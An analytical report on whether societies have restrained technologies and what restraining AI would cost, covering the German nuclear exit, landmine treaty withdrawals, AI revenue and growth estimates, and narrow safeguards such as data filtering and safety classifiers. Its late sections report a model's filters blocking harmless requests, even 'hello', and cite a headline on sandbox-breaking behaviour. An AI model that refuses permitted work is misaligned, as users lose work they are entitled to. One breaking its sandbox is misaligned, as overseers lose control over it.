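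Most Germans still wanted the reactors to close eventually. In the YouGov poll, 26 per cent supported the exit and another 32 per cent wanted only a limited extension, while 33 per cent wanted the reactors to run indefinitely. Those who wanted a limited extension objected to closing the reactors during an energy crisis. The government closed them anyway. It kept a commitment made when the cost was hard to see, even after the cost became obvious.

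Many Germans also had a substitute in mind. In a 2026 survey by the SINUS-Institut and YouGov for the fortieth anniversary of Chernobyl, 62 per cent of Germans wanted to use solar power and only 39 per cent nuclear power. A voter in 2011 who expected wind and solar power to replace the reactors could reasonably have thought the exit would cost little, although wind and solar were growing anyway and coal filled most of the gap.

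### Landmines and the protection of allies

Germany kept its commitment when the drawbacks became clearer, but several members of the treaty against anti-personnel landmines did not. The treaty, adopted in 1997, bans the production, use, storage and transfer of mines that explode when a person triggers them. By 2025 it had 166 members. Most had little reason to expect an invasion, so they probably lost little by giving up these mines.

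The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. President Bill Clinton championed a ban early on, but his government thought it still needed mines to help defend South Korea. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the United States nevertheless followed much of the treaty for years. It used banned mines only once after the treaty began, in Afghanistan in 2002, and produced no new ones. In late 2024 it agreed to supply some to Ukraine, and in December 2025 its defence secretary ordered a new policy that would allow American forces to use mines anywhere in the world.

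In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the mine ban treaty. Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) reports that they cited the increased military danger from Russia. Xinhua's *Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania officially withdraw from mine ban treaty* (2025) reports that Lithuania's defence minister spoke of a need to strengthen deterrence and defence. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's in February. Abramson reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start making mines again.

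In *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, Finland's foreign ministry promised to go on supporting the treaty's humanitarian goals. The government apparently still shared the treaty's moral aims but thought following them had become too risky. This is about as close as history comes to a test of whether a state will keep to a ban when doing so becomes more dangerous, because the weapon and the treaty had not changed and only the danger had grown.

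Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) argues that the withdrawals are more about showing resolve than about adding a useful defence, and notes that civilians made up 85 per cent of recorded landmine casualties in 2023. This may be right, but it changes only what the five governments thought they would give up by staying in the treaty. If they wanted to show Russia and their own voters that they would do everything possible to defend themselves, staying still meant a greater sacrifice than before.

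The treaty may have delayed the five countries' withdrawal. They stayed in for more than three years after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine could not leave, since the treaty does not allow a country to withdraw during an armed conflict. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the other members said it had no right to do.

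An ally's protection has sometimes served as a substitute for nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and South Korea all had the means to pursue a bomb, but they relied on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The promise was an adequate deterrent and cost them much less than an arsenal would have. Allies can also apply pressure, as the United States did in the 1970s to get South Korea to end its weapons programme. But this substitute depends on another government keeping its word. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances that did not oblige anyone to fight for it, and Russia later invaded. The five countries that left the mine treaty decided they wanted mines even though they all belong to NATO.

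### What lists of past restraint can show

Kaufmann and Pape found only one clear case of costly international moral action. Their definition requires that a policy harm the country's own citizens on balance and that many of them realise this. AI Impacts and Matthijs Maas looked for a broader kind of restraint, and each lists many more cases.

AI Impacts looks for cases of restraint by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then records how much value the actors gave up and why they resisted. Because it counts only restraint motivated by harm to others, or by risks that the decision-maker does not believe in, a good case on its list would be real evidence against the view that societies hold back only when they give up little by doing so. But it is very hard to estimate how much someone would have gained from a technology they never used.

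Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog includes more kinds of case, and some are not restraint in the sense used here. For example, weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, but nobody had decided against it. For centuries the English did not build mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Other cases are real decisions about technologies of doubtful value. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. It is hard to say what a government would have gained from such a bomb that its existing ones could not provide.

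These lists are evidence against the claim that somebody always builds a technology if it offers an advantage. To estimate how often restraint happens, we would also need a list of tempting technologies that people did develop. Maas thinks his survey may undercount restraint, since many abandoned projects leave no public record. This is plausible, but cases like the flying shuttle inflate the count, and nobody knows which error is larger. The lists also provide little information about how much people gave up, since most entries don't include an estimate.

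Maas identifies some conditions that seem to have helped countries hold back alone. The technology would have taken a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, a single institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI. The first condition also suggests that countries gave up little in many of his cases, because few people depend on a project that is years away from any profit.

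### What carried the costly cases

Moral movements helped start all three main cases here, but they did not always win. The campaign against landmines won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997, and the mine ban treaty's president received an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates in June 2025, but five European countries still left the treaty (Human Rights Watch, *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025).

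The successful movements had votes that politicians needed. British Dissenters could decide elections, and the German Greens entered government in 1998 because the Social Democrats needed a coalition partner. Kaufmann and Pape add that a movement has more influence if it can ally itself with either main party, as the abolitionists could. In Germany, a centre-right government that had recently extended the nuclear reactors' lives closed most of them.

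That government changed its position only after a disaster. German reactors were no more dangerous after Fukushima than before, but the accident changed how people saw the danger. Many people in Britain saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a punishment from God, which Kaufmann and Pape think helps to explain why the abolitionist movement grew in the 1780s and not earlier. Such disasters do not lower the cost of restraint, but they make people more willing to accept it, even if they learn little about the real risk.

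It also helped that much of the harm was hard to see or spread thinly over many people. Coal smoke killed people whose families never blamed the nuclear exit, and the lost growth of British trade did not appear on anyone's tax bill. People noticed sugar prices and the energy crisis much more, and public support was weaker in both cases. This is evidence against the hope that voters will knowingly make a large sacrifice, although the abolitionists are an exception. In 1789, for example, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned Parliament to end the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa.

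Britain was also more cautious when its safety was at stake. Abolition made little progress between 1793 and 1805, while conservatives feared that any reform might bring the French Revolution to Britain. It passed only after the navy's victory at Trafalgar had removed the main threat at sea. During the later campaign, Britain sent warships into Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there. But when it claimed a right in 1841 to check ships flying the American flag, it backed down after fierce opposition from the United States. In 1858 it began stopping slavers in Cuban waters, then withdrew, fearing that the United States might respond by seizing Cuba.

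## The view that restraint on AI is too costly to expect

People who chose restraint in the past usually had little to lose. CFCs brought in 2.2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, American officers had little use for germ weapons, and five European countries gave up landmines but reversed the decision when Russia began to look more dangerous. Someone who expects no restraint on AI can accept this history and argue that AI is the opposite case, because almost everyone can use it, armed forces want it and investors have already put enormous sums into it.

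### Why AI may be harder to give up

CFCs had many uses, but firms could look for a replacement for each. AI is harder to replace because one model can write software, check contracts, teach algebra and help design drugs. The alternative for most of these jobs is a person, who is usually slower and more expensive. A general limit on AI would therefore slow work or raise costs in nearly every industry.

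Part of what makes AI attractive is also what makes it dangerous. Nobody bought CFCs to destroy ozone, but an army would want an AI system that can break into computer networks because of that dangerous ability. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction) powerful enough to take over the internet, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. A government that believes him has a reason to slow down, but also a reason to build such a system before its enemies do. When the United States gave up germ weapons in 1969, it could fall back on nuclear weapons, but it is hard to name a weapon that would make advanced AI redundant.

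### Revenue, spending and customers

The most reliable figures come from Anthropic's share prospectus, because American law penalises companies that mislead investors in such documents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the prospectus that the company's revenue reached $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144 to 47 per cent. Computing costs rose sharply, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million.

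OpenAI's figures are less certain. The company reports "annualized" revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year. In September 2026 the press put this at about $70 billion. Hurriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) describes documents seen by the Financial Times that showed a figure close to $50 billion. An unnamed person said the higher figure included gross revenue from partnerships. OpenAI's finance chief has since publicly confirmed the lower figure. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook.

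The largest sums are going into data centres and chips. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the combined 2026 investment plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, at as much as $828 billion. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is more than ten times what the EPA expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the United States in total.

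AI companies also have many customers who would notice a limit. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed more than one billion weekly users in August. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). They include more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue (*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, 2026).

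| Measure | Figure | Basis | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | Company filing | Nolan |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of September | Close to $50 billion | Named executive | Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, end of November | $50 billion | Unnamed sources | Hindustan Times |
| Five companies' capital spending, 2026 | Up to $828 billion | Company releases and calls | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
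| Anthropic's spending commitments | $895 billion | Company filing | Nolan |
| OpenAI's computing commitments to 2030 | About $750 billion | Press report, no source given | Hindustan Times |
| OpenAI's weekly users | Over 1 billion | Company statement | Financial Express |

These figures are better evidence of how many people would oppose restraint than of what restraint would cost. Money already spent on a data centre is gone whatever governments decide, and the building could still run existing models if a limit applied only to training stronger ones. Spending commitments matter more, because Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to spend many times their yearly revenue. They therefore need sales to keep growing fast, and chip makers and cloud companies rely on them to pay. Collingridge described this kind of entrenchment, but here much of it has come before the benefits.

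The boom may also slow without any rule. Four of the five companies in the table invested more in the third quarter than their operations brought in, and on 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) says that even highly profitable companies can no longer pay for this investment out of their own earnings. If investors lose patience, a limit would take away less than it now seems to. But a government worried about a crash may be especially reluctant to announce a limit.

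### The American refusal

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. The next day a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and added, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary, without giving details, and argued that winning would help deal with the risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

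Trump also said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", and he later called the warnings a hoax. This makes his refusal weaker evidence that cost is the obstacle, because someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will refuse to give up anything to avoid it. His remarks about China concern relative cost, which would be smaller if China slowed down too.

David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, said that companies frightened by their own models could slow down without anyone's permission. He suspected Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. That suspicion is reasonable, since established firms have often gained from regulation, but Sacks overlooks what a company would lose by slowing down alone. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will not slow down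 unless the rest of the industry does. Anthropic itself says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own research. AI companies have briefly paused some of their work, but a longer slowdown will not happen if the government leaves it to companies and each one waits for the others.

### How much AI might add to output

Forgone output could be the largest cost of restraint, but economists disagree widely about how much AI will add. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made an early low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by multiplying the share of work that AI would take over by the saving on that work. He estimated that about 20 per cent of work was exposed to AI and that companies would find AI worthwhile for about 23 per cent of that within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all work. If AI makes those tasks about 14 per cent cheaper,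 productivity rises by only 0.66 per cent over the decade. With some extra investment, output rises by about 1 per cent.

Acemoglu based his estimates of savings on experiments with early chatbots and largely left out new scientific discoveries. But the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, was not much more optimistic in 2025. It forecast that AI would raise American output by 1.5 per cent by 2035.

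Anthropic's estimate is much higher. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), the company used its model Claude to estimate how much time it had saved in 100,000 conversations. Applied to the whole American economy, these savings would raise productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. In January 2026 Anthropic lowered the figure to roughly one point to allow for tasks at which Claude fails. The estimate relies on Claude's guesses about how long each job would have taken a person, rather than on measured times, and Anthropic has an interest in a high figure because it sells AI.

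The highest estimates come from models in which AI can eventually do nearly everything that people do. One such model is GATE, which the research institute Epoch AI published in 2025.

| Estimate | Effect on output | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | About 1% in total over ten years | AI takes over 4.6% of work and makes it somewhat cheaper |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | 1.5% in total by 2035 | AI spreads gradually through the exposed occupations |
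| Anthropic (2025, revised 2026) | 1.8 points of extra growth a year, later about 1 | Everyone adopts AI within ten years, but it gets no better |
| GATE (2025) | Growth above 10% a year | AI can do almost all human work, and investors pay for the computers |

Gains from AI have been uneven so far. Alphabet's cloud computing revenue more than doubled in a year, but growth in its search revenue slowed from 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 12 per cent in the third. Business Standard links the slowdown to users who read AI summaries instead of clicking on links, so some AI revenue may only replace other income. AI has not removed the need for staff. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September, yet its workforce grew by about 170 per cent in a year, as Financial Express reports.

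Anthropic's sales grew so fast that it would probably have hired many people anyway, but writing code is also only one step in producing software that people want. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and find users, and those steps limit the gains from faster coding. That limit is a good argument against the highest near-term estimates. It is a weaker argument against the possibility that AI will take over the other steps too, which matters because an early limit on AI would mostly affect models that do not exist yet.

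### What a year's delay would cost

This calculation uses round numbers for illustration and is not a forecast. Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year and AI adds one percentage point to growth each year for ten years. If we ignore compounding and all other growth, AI makes output 1 per cent higher in the first year, 2 per cent higher in the second and 10 per cent higher from the tenth year onwards.

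A one-year delay to AI would make output 1 per cent lower in each of the ten years and leave it unchanged after that. The total loss is 10 per cent of one year's output, or $12 trillion. The cost of a one-year delay therefore equals the amount that AI will eventually add to output each year, however long AI takes to reach that level.

If all human lives together are worth $12,000 trillion, a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of extinction is also worth $12 trillion. The delay is worth its cost if it reduces the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points, for example from 5 per cent to 4.8 per cent.

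The value of lives is the easier number to check. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to Jones (2025), *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*. World output per person is about a sixth of the American level. If the value of a life falls in proportion, 8.2 billion lives are worth about $13,000 trillion, close to the illustration's figure. Many people would object to valuing poor people's lives less. If every life is valued at $10 million, the total is $82,000 trillion.

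The table shows how much a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction under different assumptions. It applies the American growth estimates to the whole world. The last row assumes eight extra points of growth a year, with compounding.

| Growth from AI | Loss from a one-year delay | Break-even, lives worth $12,000 trillion | Break-even, lives worth $82,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
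| 1% in total (Acemoglu) | $1.2 trillion | 0.01 points | 0.0015 points |
| 1 point a year for ten years | $12 trillion | 0.1 points | 0.015 points |
| 1.8 points a year (Anthropic's first figure) | $22 trillion | 0.18 points | 0.026 points |
| 8 points a year for ten years | $139 trillion | 1.2 points | 0.17 points |

On most of these assumptions, a year's delay is worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly. The expert estimates of the risk that Jones cites averaged more than 10 per cent. If the risk is 10 per cent, a year's delay that removed a hundredth of it would break even on the assumptions in the second row.

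The calculation doesn't show whether a delay would reduce the risk. A year's delay might reduce it a lot if researchers used the time to learn how to control AI systems, but might increase it if a reckless competitor took the lead. The effect of delay on risk matters more than any number in the table, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it.

The claim that restraint on AI costs too much is far stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay. With the same round numbers, giving up AI permanently would cost about $350 trillion at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, and the break-even reduction would rise to about 2.9 points.

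### Growth against the risk of extinction

The delay calculation treats a dollar as equally valuable to rich and poor societies, which makes fast growth look better than it is. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, examined this problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and society can choose how long to run the AI before stopping.

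Suppose each further year of AI development raises consumption by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. Continuing is then worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones puts this ratio at about six today, but it rises as people get richer, because each extra purchase matters less while life becomes more enjoyable.

How quickly the ratio reaches ten depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If every doubling of consumption is worth the same, society should run AI for 40 years, by which time consumption would have grown 55-fold and the chance of extinction would have been about 33 per cent. If the value of extra consumption falls somewhat faster, as many economists think, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption only 57 per cent higher and a chance of extinction of about 4 per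 cent.

These answers differ because of one number, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, even extremely fast growth may justify little risk, since most of that growth would go on things that very rich people hardly need. Jones identifies one large exception. Society should accept much more risk if AI also helps people live longer, because that benefit does not lose its value in the same way.

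In his 2025 paper, Jones asked how much society should spend on making AI safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over twenty years, that sum could justify spending 5 per cent of output a year, if the money were effective. In his full model, which allows for the chance that the money is not effective, Jones still finds that spending at least 1 per cent a year is justified in most scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight.

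Jones's result concerns spending on safety research, which Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, describes as diverting funds from the AI race. But it also helps in judging the cost of restraint. In the illustration, a one-year delay costs 1 per cent of output a year for ten years, about the same as the minimum Jones recommends spending on research. Whether delay or research would be the better use of that 1 per cent depends on how much each improves safety.

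### Lives lost to delay

Jones's exception leads to the most serious moral objection to slowing AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI system that far surpassed human abilities might cure most of what kills them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building such a system to risky surgery for a disease that is fatal if untreated.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that they would have about 1,400 if AI could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching would then increase life expectancy if the chance that everyone dies is below 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 more years averages out to about 40 years. This threshold depends heavily on how much AI would extend life. If AI added only 20 years, it would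 be 33 per cent.

When Bostrom includes the option of waiting, the case for rushing becomes much weaker. Waiting gives safety research time to reduce the risk of disaster, but people die in the meantime. In his models, the best wait is usually no more than a few years, except where the initial risk is very high and research is slow. An early launch is favoured both when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because a short wait is enough.

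Bostrom also divides the wait into two periods. Researchers can study only weaker systems until superintelligence is ready, after which they can test it directly and learn faster. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. This is an argument against early restraint in particular, but it depends on someone being able to stop once the technology is ready, when the rewards for going ahead are greatest. Bostrom accepts that badly managed pauses could do more harm than good.

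His basic model probably exaggerates the loss of life from a short delay. It assumes that everyone has an average of 40 years left, regardless of age, and so a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The model's rate is too high for a short delay because most people are unlikely to die in any given year until old age.

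We can add these lives to the earlier illustration using the real death rate. If AI would have saved all 62 million people who die during a year's delay, the break-even reduction in risk would rise from 0.1 points to about 0.85. If AI would have saved only a tenth of them, it would rise to a little under 0.2. The lower figure seems more realistic for the first years, since new treatments need clinical trials and factories. For much the same reason, Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly. He adds that if ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing dramatically, people could reasonably wait decades for safer AI.

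The most disputed choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is to count only people who are alive now. Someone who cares about future generations would accept a longer delay to reduce the risk of extinction, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing and a delay would do them little harm. Bostrom leaves them out deliberately, and the forum version of the paper opens with a warning that other important factors also matter. The mathematician Haggstrom still objects in *Full speed ahead*, where he reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

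### Who would pay

Concern for only its own people doesn't explain very well why the United States refuses a delay that could greatly benefit the world. Suppose AI would eventually raise American output by 10 per cent, or about $3.1 trillion a year. At $10 million each, 340 million American lives are worth $3,400 trillion. A one-year delay would then be worthwhile for the United States if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points, almost the same as for the world. The two figures are close because Americans, who would lose more income from delay than most people, also place a higher dollar value on their lives.

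If the United States delayed alone, it would still pay the whole $3.1 trillion and might also lose its lead over China. The risk would fall by much less if Chinese companies kept going. A joint delay that cut the risk by 0.2 points would be worth twice what it cost Americans, while a delay by the United States alone that cut it by 0.05 points would not be worth the cost. A government can therefore reasonably reject restraint even when it agrees that everyone would be better off if all countries held back.

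Companies have even less reason to accept the bargain. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would earn about $68 billion in a year. Suppose a pause cost the company only a tenth of that, and the company counted only the lives of its roughly 5,300 employees, at $10 million each. Reducing their risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $53 million, less than a hundredth of the $6.8 billion it would lose. Nearly all the benefit would go to people who pay the company nothing for it. Sacks pointed out that companies may have to pay damages if their products enable a cyberattack. That gives them a reason to be careful, but the threat of a lawsuit doesn't extend to extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

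Voters could make governments take the wider view, as they did in Britain over the slave trade, but they would have to care about the people who would gain from a delay. Many of those people live in other countries or may live in the distant future, and a participant in one online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* remarked that voters and governments give little weight to either group.

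People also differ in how much risk they should accept for their own sake. In Bostrom's models, old, ill or poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more than humanity as a whole, since they give no weight to future generations. Building a dangerous system may therefore be a risk worth taking for the people who decide, even if it is a bad risk for everyone else.

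## Whether narrow limits on dangerous capabilities are cheap

The estimates of what delay would cost were based on a limit on AI as a whole. A narrow capability limit is a rule or safeguard that removes or withholds one dangerous ability of an AI system and leaves the rest. Very few people who use AI want to design a virus or break into a bank's computers, so limiting only those abilities would leave everyone else with nearly all they pay for. The United States made similar distinctions when it banned CFCs in spray cans but not in refrigerators, and when it gave up germ weapons but not tear gas.

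A narrow limit on a dangerous capability should be cheap if the capability is easy to separate from useful ones and few people have a good reason to want it. Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training text, screen users' requests and the model's answers, or reserve the full model for vetted users.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can limit what a language model learns about a subject by removing text on that subject from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A program searched every document for terms common in papers on dangerous biology, and about 92 per cent of documents contained too few to be flagged. The strictest filter removed every flagged document. A milder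 one used a small AI model to check some of them and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

To test how much knowledge of the subject remained in the models, the researchers first had to repair a standard multiple-choice test, because always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent. On one version of the repaired test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge and common sense. The effect of the filtering largely persisted after further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject.

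On this evidence, the limit requires giving up almost nothing. However, the models were far smaller than frontier models, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). The questions also covered harmless facts that stand in for knowledge about weapons, and they show little about whether a model could help with real laboratory work.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report a weaker effect from a similar experiment at Anthropic. They removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The model kept its useful abilities, but its score on a test of harmful ones fell only a third of the way to what it would get by guessing.

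Filtering out individual tokens may work better than filtering out whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes experiments that tested this on medicine. With the filter, a model with 1.8 billion parameters would have needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to learn medicine as well as it would have without it. The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for filtering the data of frontier models. But people badly need medical knowledge, and the filter removes it from the model for every user.

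Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering training data "a blunt instrument" because a company that wanted one version of a model for a vetted virology laboratory and another for the public would have to train two models, at enormous expense. Researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic tried a cheaper method called GRAM, which adds a removable module to the model for each dangerous subject. Only the virology module learns from training text about virology, for example, and the developer can later delete that module or leave it in place for trusted users. With four modules, a single training run produced a model that could be offered with any of 16 combinations of subjects. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering and did not harm general performance.

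Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products. The largest model in the tests had 5 billion parameters, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text rather than how well it did useful work. They also warn that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

There may be a simpler way to exempt trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use information about the missing subject if someone supplies it with the question. This is a weakness in a model that anyone can download, but a company that controls access to its model could connect it to a specialist database for trusted users only.

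Nobody outside the large companies knows what filtering costs at full scale. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, calling the companies "incredibly secretive" about their training data. OpenAI disclosed that it filtered hazardous biology from the training data for a model it released for download in 2025, so it evidently considered the cost acceptable in that case.

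### Screening requests and answers

A developer can also leave the knowledge in the model and block its use. A classifier, usually a smaller AI system, checks requests and answers and stops those that look dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of such a system on 5,000 conversations chosen at random from Claude's ordinary traffic. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and running the model took 23.7 per cent more computing power.

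For a company with Anthropic's computing bill, 23.7 per cent is a lot of money. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that saves computing power by checking exchanges in two stages. A very simple test uses signals inside the model to screen each exchange, and slower classifiers examine only those it flags as suspicious. This design was the most efficient and the most robust of the four compared.

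Anthropic's biology filters originally covered only a narrow selection of questions related to weapons. In June 2026 it greatly broadened its limits when it released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while Claude Mythos 5 was for vetted organisations and had some of those filters lifted. If a filter stops a request to Fable, a weaker model, Claude Opus, can answer instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says the filters intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That rate may have been more than ten times the increase in refusals measured in 2025, although sessions and conversations are not quite the same, and an answer from Opus is better than a refusal.

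The narrow filters no longer seemed enough because the models had improved. A model that can do real scientific work may help a malicious researcher with steps that look innocent on their own. Anthropic therefore blocked nearly all use of the model for biology at first, which left biologists without its help but let everyone else have it sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

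These limits reduce performance much more on some tasks than an average score shows. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results from the testing firm Vals AI. On Vals's overall index of economically useful tasks, Fable scored 75.14 per cent when Opus answered the blocked questions and 74.92 per cent when Vals counted them as failures. On graduate-level science questions, counting blocked questions as failures lowered Fable's score from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent and its rank from second to ninety-fourth.

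Some of the blocked requests were plainly harmless. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Mike Famulare, a scientist who models diseases for the Gates Foundation, as saying that Fable handed over to Opus in "essentially every session", including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Such errors also cost Anthropic business. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions.

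Anthropic has since made the filters more precise. The table is based on the company's announcements, including *Made with Fable 5.1*, and on Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| Public version | Released | Change in blocked requests | Still blocked or sent to Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | – | Most biology and chemistry, offensive cybersecurity |
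| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | About 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 85% fewer in basic biology and medicine than Fable 5 at launch | Research biology, penetration testing, writing exploits |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | About 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology than Fable 5.1 | Most biology research, penetration testing, writing exploits |

These percentages are not fully comparable, because Anthropic took them from different products and kinds of request. Taken at face value, they imply that Fable now blocks about a sixth as many cybersecurity requests as at launch and about a tenth as many in biology. Part of the fall came from a narrower limit, since Fable 5.1 was the first version that let the public search for flaws in software. Anthropic says the filters of Fable 5.2 are as robust as those of the previous version. If so, much of the early burden on users came from imprecise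 filters and did not have to last.

### Restricting access to vetted users

OpenAI made a similar choice in September 2026, when it began to release GPT-6 Astra in a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic's two versions are better evidence about cost because they share the same underlying model. In most markets, the price difference between a full and a limited product would show roughly how much customers value the missing part. But *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the same price for both, $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes, down from $10 and $50 for the earlier versions. Customers cannot get Mythos by offering more money, so its price doesn't show what they would pay to avoid the limits.

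Most of the burden falls on people who fail the vetting or are still waiting for it. Anthropic opened its first Mythos model to a small group of cyber defenders in April 2026. By June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200. Biologists waited longer. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered researchers up to $50,000 in credits per project, but those in biology and chemistry could still use only the Opus models. By then, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a separate life sciences access programme it developed with the American government. Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to organisations in the United States.

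The work that biologists missed could be valuable. Anthropic reports that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed bound to their targets, whereas 10 to 15 per cent is typical in the field. A laboratory that needs ten working designs would therefore have to test about 20 designs from Mythos, compared with 67 to 100 at the typical rate.

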